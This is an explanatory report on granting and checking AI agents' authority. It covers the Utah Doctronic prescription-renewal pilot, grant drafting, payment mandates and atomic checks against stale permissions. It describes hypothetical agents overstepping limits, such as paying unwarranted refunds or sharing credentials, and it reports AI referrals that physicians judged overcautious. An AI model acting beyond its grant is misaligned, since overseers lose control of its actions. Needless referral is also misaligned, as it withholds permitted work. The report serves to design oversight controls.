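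The system cannot start a drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The list originally held 191 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes. It leaves out controlled substances and injections.

A Utah physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and then they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Some news reports give different thresholds. After the first 250 patients, a renewal can become binding before Doctronic's physicians review it, and the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop it.

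The state's own grant to Doctronic can also lapse. It ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, so anyone relying on the agreement after the first 12 months should confirm the extension with the state. Either the office or Doctronic may end it at any time. If a change in the law affects the agreement and the parties cannot agree new terms, it ends retroactively, from the day the new law took effect. Renewals that the system issued during the negotiations could then have had no protection, even though the agreement appeared to be in force.

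In the first five months, the period covered by the latest published results, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred 28 per cent to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed those, and at least one of the two found 97 per cent of all the recommended renewals appropriate. If nobody had reviewed the recommendations first, about two in every 100 requests would have gone to a pharmacy without either physician's support. Physicians thought that 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state is in no hurry to reduce that figure.

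The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The larger weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement suggests that the system handles the information it has acceptably, but doesn't show how often it missed information that would have changed the decision. A better test would give another physician the patient's full medical record and count how many renewals that physician would refuse.

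Seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every renewal. No published results yet cover renewals issued without physician review. In an earlier status note, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It also acknowledged that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

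On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, including one by August AI for renewals and one by Nolla Health for first-time prescriptions of acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that before the state reduces physician review, Nolla's system must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and must never miss a case in which the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's 91 per cent would not have met Nolla's standard, though the two pilots involve different decisions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) adds that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

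These systems deal directly with patients, so the exclusion for software that advises professionals does not appear to cover them. Utah can set aside only its own enforcement, and federal law still applies. However, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### The case for autonomous renewal and the case against it

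The three arrangements leave different gaps between a look at the patient and a dose:

| | Advice a clinician signs | Utah renewals after the first phase | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a clinician authorises | Each order | The original prescription | The system and its initial settings |
| What the software decides | What to recommend | Whether the patient continues the drug | How much insulin to give, and when |
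| Last look at the patient before a dose | In hospital, the nurse's. At home, often none after the prescription | The AI's questions, up to 90 days earlier | A glucose reading, minutes earlier |
| Change most likely to escape notice | One after the signature that nobody looks for | One that the patient does not know about or mention | Anything that glucose readings reveal too late |

Utah's main argument for the pilot is access to care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. That wait can also endanger patients without anyone making a wrong decision, for example if someone runs out of blood pressure tablets. An AI system could deal with an eligible request in minutes.

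The memorandum also points out that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics imagine, since clinics may approve them in batches with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records, limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If the alternative is a hurried approval, a system that asks every patient about side effects may do better.

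The figure of 125,000 American deaths a year that supporters often cite exaggerates what faster renewals could achieve. It is an estimate of deaths associated with failure to take medicines as prescribed, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes only about 30 per cent of that problem to difficulty in obtaining prescriptions. Even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. A quick renewal does not help them, or people who have the tablets but do not take them.

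The first objection is that the system may never learn about some changes. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's lisinopril because their kidneys are failing, and doesn't replace it with another drug. The patient, confused by the discharge instructions, later photographs the old bottle and asks for more. There may be no newer prescription for the system to find, and the memorandum acknowledges that an old prescription can remain nominally active in dispensing data after a doctor has discontinued the drug. The system asks about recent illness, but if the patient leaves out the hospital stay, the other steps are unlikely to reveal it.

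The original doctor, who knows why the drug was stopped, may not catch the mistake either. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic leaves patients to tell their own doctors about a renewal, though it also sends the data to Surescripts, where it is available to connected record systems. A doctor who hasn't been told about the renewal may have no reason to look there.

In the memorandum, the state considered making renewal conditional on access to a full health record or a free video appointment with a clinician. It preferred to require Doctronic to recommend one of these and record why a patient declines. It reasoned that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not support this reasoning very well, since it includes lisinopril and metformin, a diabetes drug,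 and the state itself gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of what a full record adds. The state also concedes that a patient's history is most informative in long-term illness, which is the pilot's sole focus.

Responsibility is also unclear. Each renewal carries a prescriber's name, but after the first phase that prescriber may not have seen it before it went out. Utah agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they did not deal directly with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the state proposed removing that clause. The legal scholar Michelle Mello, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, found the agreement unclear about who is responsible for injuries. She also warned that a company may change a system substantially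 after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, noting that a physician still reviews every renewal. This review answers the objection only for the first phase, and the later phases are the reason for running the pilot.

The arguments for access are strongest where a mistaken renewal would do little harm and a missed dose would do more. They are weak for drugs such as apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the memorandum proposed screening questions before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, and a visit to a physician at about 90 days to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug. Physicians would then review the treatment twice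 a year, and the system could not release the drug without current laboratory results. For flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, the state proposed ending AI renewals altogether.

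## Writing the grant, its scope, conditions and expiry

Utah proposed its restrictions on apixaban and flecainide in May 2026, months after announcing the pilot. An institution can settle questions like these before it delegates anything, by working through six steps:

1. Decide whether to delegate the decision at all.
2. Name the principal, including the post whose holder answers for the grant.
3. State the permitted actions, their limits and their purpose.
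4. List the conditions that must still hold at the binding moment.
5. Set an expiry, and say how much authority the agent may pass on.
6. Name who may withdraw the grant, and who steps in if that person is unavailable.

Drafters save work if they first check whether software may make the decision at all, and then set the grant's limits and expiry date. Medicare's pilot, for example, lets only a licensed clinician refuse a request, so no limit or expiry date could make a refusal by software valid.

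For the retailer's refund agent, the finished grant might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Delegation | The agent may pay refunds. Only staff may refuse one |
| 2. Principal | The retailer, through whoever is finance manager |
| 3. Actions, limits, purpose | Refunds to the original card, up to £100 each and £30,000 a day, to repay customers for goods they have sent back |
| 4. Conditions at payment | The grant still stands, the warehouse has logged the return, and nobody has already refunded the order |
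| 5. Expiry and passing on | Ends at 18:00 each day. One other agent may look up orders, and it may pass nothing on |
| 6. Withdrawal | The finance manager or the duty manager. Withdrawal also stops refunds in the payment queue |

The last entry settles what the manager's withdrawal at noon left unclear, which was whether it covered the £60 refund already in the queue.

### Deciding whether to delegate at all

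An agent that performs a task well may still be the wrong one to hold authority for it. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, points out that a system can handle one step of a process well and fail at the next, even when the two look alike. In a field experiment that supports this, GPT-4 improved the speed and quality of management consultants' work on some tasks but made them correct less often on another. The model is now old, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks a current system would fail.

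Holmström advises managers to ask separately whether the agent has proved reliable in this process and whether anyone has written down the terms of its authority. If both answers are yes, they can authorise the agent and monitor it. A reliable agent without written terms is the most dangerous case, because its usefulness tempts people to let it do more. An unproven agent with written terms can be piloted, but one with neither proven reliability nor written terms should not be used in live operations.

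A much stricter rule would deny AI systems irreversible authority unless they pass a test. LaPosta (2026), in *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposes this for conversational systems, whose fluency encourages people to stop checking their work. A system has to demonstrate three properties:

- *persistent identity*, meaning that the same accountable unit survives restarts and reinstallation, and does not depend on the operator restoring a prompt or a database;
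- *internal tension*, meaning that the system keeps to its constraints under pressure and without reminders;
- *internalised consequence*, meaning that penalties for violations stay on record and nobody can erase them unnoticed.

A system that lacks any of these may advise, but a person must release each irreversible action with a key that the software cannot access. Even a system with all three would need other controls.

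The test for internal tension is the easiest to run. By default it uses 30 tempting prompts, each worded in five ways, and runs each wording from three fresh starts, for a total of 450 trials. If the system breaks its constraints with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁵⁰. This chance is about 99 per cent for a fault that appears once in 100 trials, but only 36 per cent for one that appears once in 1,000. The formula assumes the trials are independent, which is doubtful when all 450 come from 30 prompts.

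The penalty test is harder to interpret because it checks whether a penalty stays on record, not whether the record changes what the system does next, and because LaPosta does not specify what a penalty for software would be. The paper reports no experimental trial, leaves each institution to set the rate of violations it tolerates, and excludes the case of a malicious operator with full access to the system.

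An institution could not defend a decision to delegate by citing a pass on this test. LaPosta's fallback, a human-held key for irreversible actions, needs no test and makes sense where those actions are rare and serious. It would not suit frequent irreversible actions such as the adjustments in automated insulin delivery, where somebody might have to approve 288 a day.

### Actions, limits and purpose

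*GenAI*, a section of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The distinction between actual and intended authority matters when drafting a grant. If the grant limits refunds to £100, the payment system can block an agent that tries to pay £150. An agent that pays £90 to calm an angry customer who has returned nothing stays within the limit but defeats the purpose of the grant. Unless the grant states that purpose, a reviewer has little basis for calling the payment wrong.

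Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, adds in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A new clerk would probably guess that refunds are for returned goods, but an agent may need to be told. Ruppert also reports that brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, but does not say how many firms use them. Neither document creates new rules, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

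Holmström proposes recording the terms in a *delegation contract*, an internal document with no legal force between the parties. It is for recurring work in which an AI system's output can become the organisation's action without much human rework, so an employee who uses a chatbot to edit a memo does not need one. The contract places the agent in one of three tiers, which Holmström illustrates with a billing department:

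- **Advisory:** the agent drafts a reply about an invoice, and an employee sends it.
- **Conditional automation:** the agent sends the reply itself if the invoice matches the ledger, the wording follows approved policy and nothing calls for human review.
- **Delegated execution:** the agent closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, while staff monitor the results.

Moving up a tier requires a new decision. The manager responsible for the work proposes the use, technical staff supply evidence that the agent can do it, and risk or legal staff review the terms. A senior business owner then approves the tier before the agent can change records or contact customers. In the sample contract, the agent may send a standard invoice reply but may not waive a fee or alter payment terms.

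The billing department is an illustration, so it does not show that such contracts reduce errors. The sample's entry on maximum damage also mentions dollar value, type of customer and jurisdiction but leaves out the figures, which are the hardest part.

### Testing an action against the whole grant

A grant written this way contains several kinds of condition, and an action has to meet all of them. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions that do so the *delegation envelope*. They define it with four *predicates*, or tests that are either true or false, and illustrate them with an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves:

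| Predicate | What it asks | Rebooking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, σ | Is this the right task? | The right traveller arrives before the meeting starts |
| Evidentiary, ε | Are the grounds acceptable? | The travel policy is current and the fares are less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural, π | Is the method allowed? | The agent checks the policy before it searches, and can release any fare it holds |
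| Institutional, ι | Does the agent have authority? | The trip is domestic, in the same cabin, and costs at most $200 more |

The formula for the envelope at time *t* is:

Dₜ(Kₜ) = {a ∈ Aₜ : σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a)}

Aₜ is all the actions open to the agent, Kₜ is the written terms, and ∧ means "and". An action *a* is in the envelope only if all four predicates are true.

Suppose that at 11:40 the agent finds a suitable domestic flight for $160 more. At 11:50 the fare data is ten minutes old, so the agent may ask the airline to hold the seat. If the request waits in a queue until 12:10, the data is 30 minutes old and the evidentiary test fails, even if the flight, the price and the agent's permission are unchanged. A flight costing $230 more would fail the institutional test at any time.

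Often the agent can only estimate whether a condition holds, for example when it has to interpret a travel policy written in ordinary English. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version:

Dₜᵅ(Kₜ) = {a ∈ Aₜ : Prₜ[σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a) | hₜ, Kₜ] ≥ α(R(a))}

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, hₜ is the history so far, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agent's confidence is 99 per cent in the task, 97 per cent in the evidence, 98 per cent in the method and 99 per cent in its authority. The shortfalls from 100 per cent add up to 7 per cent, so the chance that all four conditions hold is at least 93 per cent and at most 97 per cent, the lowest of the four figures. If the company requires 90 per cent confidence to hold a seat and 99 per cent to buy a ticket, the agent may hold the seat but must not buy the ticket.

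The formula's weakness is that a language model may misread the policy and still assign a high probability to its reading, in which case the formula would approve the action. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be wrong or manipulated. Their paper is conceptual and reports no test, and both work for a company that develops related systems. For serious actions, a drafter should prefer conditions that ordinary software can verify, such as a price or a date.

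The basic formula also treats every action as either inside or outside the grant, but Armesto and Kolb want an agent to ask when an action is near the boundary. The grant therefore has to define "near", perhaps as any fare increase between $180 and $200.

Testing actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on sequences of actions, which can restrict their order or cumulative risk, or prevent the same party from both drafting and approving a payment. The refund agent needs such a condition because, with only the limit of £100 per refund, it could spend £360,000 in an hour by paying one refund a second.

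### Expiry and passing authority on

Holmström's template has a date for the next review but no expiry date, so the authority continues if nobody carries out the review. If Citigroup had set its pandemic threshold of 15 per cent to expire after three months, the control would have returned to 5 per cent unless somebody extended the change.

Bucci and colleagues say a grant should end when the reason for it ends, even if its expiry date has not arrived. The date limits the damage if nobody notices that the reason has gone. The date should apply to the task as well as to the agent's login, because software often renews logins automatically, whether or not anyone still wants the work done.

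Expiry is one of several limits that a grant can combine. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation:

| Type | Effect | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the delegator may do | It has all the finance manager's powers |
| Scoped | The agent receives only some powers | It may pay refunds but not award loyalty points |
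| Conditional | The authority holds only while stated facts are true | It may refund only returns the warehouse has logged |
| Depth-bounded | Authority may pass on only a set number of times | It may use one other agent, which may not use a third |
| Temporal | The authority holds only for a set time | It may pay refunds until 18:00 |
| Group | Several principals must approve the delegation | The finance manager and the head of customer service must both sign |

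Ibrahim and Li of Huawei object to relying on access tokens whose contents stay fixed once issued. In their design, software looks up the current relationships each time an agent asks for access. For example, if Bob gives an agent access for an hour, the agent can open a folder only while his delegation stands, Bob himself may view the folder, and the agent is working in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to.

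If the grant is tied to Bob personally, the agent loses access when he does. That is sensible for Bob's personal assistant but awkward for a retailer, whose refunds would stop whenever the finance manager changed jobs. Attaching the grant to the finance manager's post avoids this, provided that each new manager also reviews it.

Bucci and colleagues warn that if agents are banned from passing authority to other agents, they may share their credentials instead, which hands over all their authority when a small part would do. They recommend allowing an agent to pass on authority but checking at every step that it gives no more than it holds.

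### What a payment mandate fixes in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records many of these drafting choices in signed digital documents for shopping. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, announced on 28 April 2026 that it would build on the protocol. The version published in late August was still 0.2. That version replaced the "intent" and "cart" mandates described in older accounts, according to developer notes from FARIGATE.

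AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* now has a *checkout mandate*, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate*, which shows the payment companies how it may pay. Each can be open or closed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
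|---|---|---|
| When it is signed | Before the agent has found a purchase | When the purchase is final |
| Who normally signs | The shopper | The shopper if present, otherwise the agent |
| What it fixes | The shoes, the price limit, the permitted cards and the agent that may use it | The exact items, merchant and amount |
| What it leaves open | The date and exact price, and the merchant unless the shopper names one | Whether an absent shopper still wants the shoes |

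The open mandate is a grant, and the closed mandate makes one proposed purchase ready to become binding. When the shopper is absent, the agent presents both mandates. The merchant and payment companies must then use conventional software, not a language model, to check that the purchase meets the signed conditions. A merchant who finds the request too vague can require the shopper to return and confirm it.

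AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. That expiry is easy to choose for a purchase this afternoon, but harder for one that waits for a price to fall. Suppose the shopper allows three months, buys the shoes in a shop after two, and forgets about the agent. If the online price then drops to $95, the agent buys a second pair, and the purchase meets every condition the shopper signed.

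The protocol also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, so that it cannot use one permission for several purchases. But this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies should also watch for repeat use. Version 0.2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Google did not design the protocol for benefits or prescriptions, although an institution could borrow its two stages.

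### When nobody can withdraw the grant

The shopper who forgot the agent could at least have cancelled the order if reminded. Bucci and colleagues are concerned with people who no longer can. They use *subject agency state* for the degree to which the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect, confirm or revoke what the agent does, and describe five states:

| State of the person | What the agent may do |
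|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Do only what the person approved in advance for this state, and hold any new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Act under a representative designated beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the relevant legal authority, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

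Software would infer a person's state from signs such as whether they reply and behave as usual. According to Bucci and colleagues, current authorisation standards do not include such a signal, and it is still unsettled who should have the authority to determine someone's state.

There is a serious risk that the agent will ignore new instructions from someone fully able to give them, because a person who acts out of character may simply have changed their mind. A grant could reduce this risk by treating instructions to stop differently from instructions to do more. Wrongly pausing a purchase does little harm, but the same rule would be dangerous for an insulin pump.

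Bucci and colleagues have individuals in mind, but an institution faces a similar problem when a post is vacant or its holder is on leave. The grant should name a deputy with the same power to withdraw it. If neither can be reached, it could restrict the agent to actions that staff can reverse later. (Getting the withdrawal to a running system is a separate task.)

### Narrow grants and broad ones

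Every limit in a grant sends some cases back to people. Suppose the retailer receives 600 refund requests a day: 420 for up to £50, 150 for between £50 and £100, and 30 for more. If staff need two minutes for each case above the agent's limit, the choice looks like this:

| Agent's limit | Cases for staff | Staff time a day | Most that 20 queued refunds could cost if permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
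| £50 | 180 | 6 hours | £1,000 |
| £100 | 30 | 1 hour | £2,000 |

On these figures, the higher limit is better because it saves five hours a day and adds at most £1,000 to the loss on the rare day when permission ends suddenly. The lower limit could easily be better for apixaban or a large share order, where the harm from one wrong action may outweigh months of saved staff time.

A narrow grant can also become broad. Bucci and colleagues point out that people who receive too many requests may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. Others keep the limit but stop reading the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. The institution then has a broad grant in practice, without having decided its limits.

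It is usually better to set limits according to the consequences of each action than to apply the same limits to everything. The travel agent can have wide freedom to hold seats, which it can release, and little or none to buy tickets. A short expiry also helps, because broad powers granted for a day are less likely to be out of date when the agent uses them than the same powers granted for a year. But a person has to decide each day whether to renew the permission, because the expiry provides almost no protection if software renews it automatically.

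Armesto and Kolb propose measuring two error rates. The *over-escalation rate* is the share of cases that an agent refers to people even though the grant covers them. The *false-autonomy rate* is the share of unauthorised actions that it carries out without referring them. Neither is useful alone, because an agent can bring the first to zero by referring nothing and the second to zero by referring everything.

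Neither rate measures whether the limit is right. To judge whether £50 is too low, the retailer could look at what staff do with the 150 daily requests between £50 and £100. If staff approve 148 of them unchanged, the limit is probably too low, unless they are approving requests without reading them.

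## Checking authority again when the action commits

Agents can break a shared limit even when each one obeys it. Suppose two agents at the same company pay suppliers from one account, with a joint limit of £1,000 a day. Each has a £600 invoice to pay, and the payment software checks the day's total before it sends a transfer:

| Time | Event | Total paid today |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The software checks agent A's transfer. £0 + £600 is within the limit, so it passes | £0 |
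| 10:00:01 | The software checks agent B's transfer. £0 + £600 is within the limit, so it passes | £0 |
| 10:00:02 | The software pays A's invoice | £600 |
| 10:00:03 | The software pays B's invoice | £1,200 |

Each transfer was within the limit on its own, but together they exceeded it by £200. Both grants were in force, and both checks gave the right answer when they ran. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the software checked one state of the account and acted on another. A more careful check at 10:00:01 would not have helped, because the total was zero at that time.

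### Joining the check to the payment

The remedy is to make the check and the payment a single step that nothing can interrupt. The software locks the daily total, reads it, tests the transfer, makes the payment, updates the total and releases the lock. Agent B's transfer has to wait for A's to finish. The software then reads £600, finds that another £600 would exceed the daily limit, and refuses the transfer.

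Engineers call such a step *atomic*. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, sets out to prove that nothing weaker can guarantee the result. The proof treats a system as a set of states, with events that move it from one state to another. In a *split* system the check and the effect are separate events, so something else can happen between them:

s → check passes → outside event → s* → action takes effect

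The action is permissible in state s but not in state s*, yet the system carries it out in s* because it relies on the check made in s. For agent B, s is the account with nothing spent, and A's payment is the outside event that changes it to s*, the account with £600 spent. In an atomic system, A's payment could not arrive between the check and the effect, because there is no state between them.

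The proof assumes that:

- some action is permissible in one state, and an outside event can make it impermissible;
- the system cannot prevent, delay or reorder outside events, which may fall between a check and its effect;
- a check sees only the state at the time it runs;
- the check is always right about the state it sees.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that outside events can occur at any time. This includes the gap between authorisation and binding effect, so the theorem comes close to restating its premises. The fault cannot occur in a system that handles one request at a time. Fernandez accepts this, and counts a lock or a database transaction as a way of building the atomic step.

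The proof is more useful for ruling out partial fixes. A more detailed policy or a faster link to the account data still leaves a gap. Repeating the check just before payment also leaves one, because another payment can arrive after the repeated check. An ordinary database transaction ensures that the payment goes through completely or not at all, but if the permission check runs before the transaction starts, the permission may have lapsed by the time the payment goes through.

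Fernandez classifies eight access-control mechanisms, including the widely used Open Policy Agent and Amazon's access management service, and calls only one of them, Fernandez's own protocol, fully atomic. Institutions need not replace their policy software, because Fernandez allows that an existing policy engine can supply the decision if the system around it performs the check and the action as one step.

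### The check in order

A full check just before an action takes effect has six steps:

1. Compare the pending action with the approved one.
2. Confirm that the grant is still in force.
3. Confirm that the facts behind the approval are still current.
4. Add the action to any running total and compare the result with the limit.
5. Permit the action if it passes every test, and otherwise refuse it.
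6. Record the result.

For a transfer, step 1 compares the payee, amount and account. Das (2026), in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, proposes that the component releasing an action should work out these details from the pending request itself, instead of trusting a description that came with it, and refuse the action if any of them don't match. The design is untested and comes from an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts expire after six months and are not standards. Das also lists related patent filings, which anyone planning to build the design should check.

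The software can make the comparison in step 1 before it takes the lock, as long as nobody can alter the request afterwards. It should run steps 2 to 5 while holding the lock, because other people can change the results.

A version number makes step 2 quick. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an example in which a system approves a trading agent's order under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which raises the version to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the gateway rejects it because it still carries number 41. A check for policy changes alone would have let the order through, because nobody had edited the policy. Shajari tested the rejection of outdated orders with a simulated broker, not a live market.

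Steps 2 and 3 must check the same approval, or two approvals that each pass only one step can be accepted as one valid approval. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a supplier's record. A colleague then edits the record, making it version 8. The manager approves the change again for version 8, then withdraws that second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. If the software doesn't require both checks to pass for the same approval, it finds that the first is live and the second matches the current version. The change goes through although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro constructed such cases for testing and did not find one in a real product.

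At step 5 the software may also refer the case to a person. Fernandez shows that this moves the gap later, because the facts can change again after the person approves and before the action takes effect. The system therefore has to repeat the check when it acts on that approval.

### How fast authority goes stale

The risk of a stale grant depends on the time since someone last confirmed it. If principals revoke grants at random, once in 30 days on average, the chance of a revocation within t days is:

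P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

| Time from last check to effect | Chance of revocation in between |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | About 1 in 26 million |
| 1 hour | 0.14% |
| 1 day | 3.3% |
| 7 days | 21% |
| 30 days | 63% |

An hour between check and payment looks safe for one payment but less so for an agent that makes many. If an agent makes 2,400 payments a day, each an hour after its authority was last checked, about three a day on average would go out under a revoked grant. But they would arrive together, because a single revocation affects every payment in the queue, so the company would see nothing wrong for weeks and then about 100 unauthorised payments in an hour.

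Real revocations are also less random than the formula assumes. A company is more likely to withdraw a grant just after a fraud or a software fault, which is when the queued payments are most likely to be bad.

Facts can change much faster than grants. If other payments alter an account's total once a minute on average, the chance of a change within one second is 1 − e^(−1/60), or about 1.7 per cent. A check one second before payment would therefore usually be good enough for the grant, but not for a shared total.

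### Why revocation and action still race

An atomic step cannot act on a revocation that has not arrived. If the finance manager clicks "withdraw" at noon and the message takes a fifth of a second to reach the payment system, a payment made in the first tenth of a second goes through. Bucci and colleagues describe the revocation and the request as concurrent in the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's sense. Neither event could have affected the other, so nothing in the system establishes which came first.

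The lock at least puts the revocation and the payment in order. The payment system either records the revocation first and refuses the payment, or makes the payment first and applies the revocation to later payments. The terms of a grant can specify that a revocation takes effect when the payment system records it. The system should then tell the manager which payments it made before that.

The race is harder to contain when one service holds the grants and another holds the money, because an ordinary lock covers only one of them. A common solution is a short-lived credential, which the payment system accepts without checking with the grant service. Payments can continue if the grant service fails, but a revoked credential still works until it expires. If credentials last ten minutes, one revoked at a random moment works for another five minutes on average, and the agent must renew its credential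 144 times a day.

A live status check queries the grant service before every payment, so a revocation takes effect at the next check. This delays each payment and makes payments depend on the grant service. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A revocation can also arrive after the service responds but before the payment is made.

Santos-Grueiro built a combination of the two. The approval service checks the grant and issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for one exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step. A revocation after the reservation is issued may come too late to stop that action, but the exposure lasts no longer than the reservation's lifetime plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

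The lifetime has to suit the delays in the system. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen client programs sent requests at once from a cloud machine, each to change a different record. With a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, 95.5 per cent of the changes went through, rising to 99.95 per cent at 300 milliseconds and 100 per cent at one second. In an earlier test on a desktop computer, one client program sent all sixteen requests, and almost none succeeded within 100 milliseconds because a typical reservation waited about a third of a second in that program.

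Longer lifetimes did not help when all sixteen requests were for the same record. Each time, one change succeeded and made the other fifteen reservations out of date. A busy shared account could have the same problem if each reservation depended on an exact balance. Reserving part of the limit would be better, so that agent A's £600 leaves £400 for others.

### What tests on AI agents have found

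Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use faults in language-model agents. They took 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks from an existing benchmark, each requiring an agent to use at least two tools. From the correct sequence of steps for each task, they judged that 56 could contain the fault, because an early step reads something that a later step assumes has not changed.

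Using GPT-4o, now an old model, they tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Software that watched for risky pairs of steps caught 25 per cent of the faults in the benchmark's own sequences and 14 per cent in the agent's plans.
- Fusing two risky steps into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

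With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a fault fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of about three on 66 tasks. These counts appear to come from the monitoring software, which missed most faults, so the true shares could be much higher. The fused tools helped more, but by Fernandez's reasoning a gap of 0.07 seconds still matters unless the tool also blocks other changes during it.

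*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only two papers on this problem. One of them, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), deals with agents that use web browsers. After such an agent chooses a button, the page may change before the click takes effect, so the click does something different. According to the review, this fault was common across ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

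Later tests measured which checks work and how many actions they refuse. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used 16 computer administration tasks, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They inserted changes just before the database applied each action. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

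| Check | Unsafe actions, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| A separate check just before the action | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Atomic: has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Atomic: has this record changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Atomic: do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

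The separate check did no better than no check because the experimenters placed every change inside the gap. When changes arrived at random times, unsafe actions got through in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts with the separate check, compared with up to 66 per cent without a check in one of the busiest settings. A separate check may therefore be enough for a minor action that staff can undo, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

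The check on conditions did best, but it depends on someone listing the right ones. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the listed conditions did not cover, and this check missed all five. The two cruder checks caught the three in which the record itself had changed. None of the three atomic checks detected that other users had exhausted a shared quota, because the database kept the quota in a different table. A check on the two £600 transfers would fail in the same way if the software locked each invoice but not the daily total.

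Adding the missing condition is not always enough. In a further experiment, the database was supposed to refuse to delete a file that another program still needed. Zheng and colleagues added a test for this, which worked when the other program had already registered its need but failed in all 100 trials in which the registration overlapped with the deletion. The fault disappeared only when both programs had to take the same lock, which added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion. Every person and program that can spend from an account with a shared spending limit therefore has to go through the same lock, whether or not an AI agent is involved.

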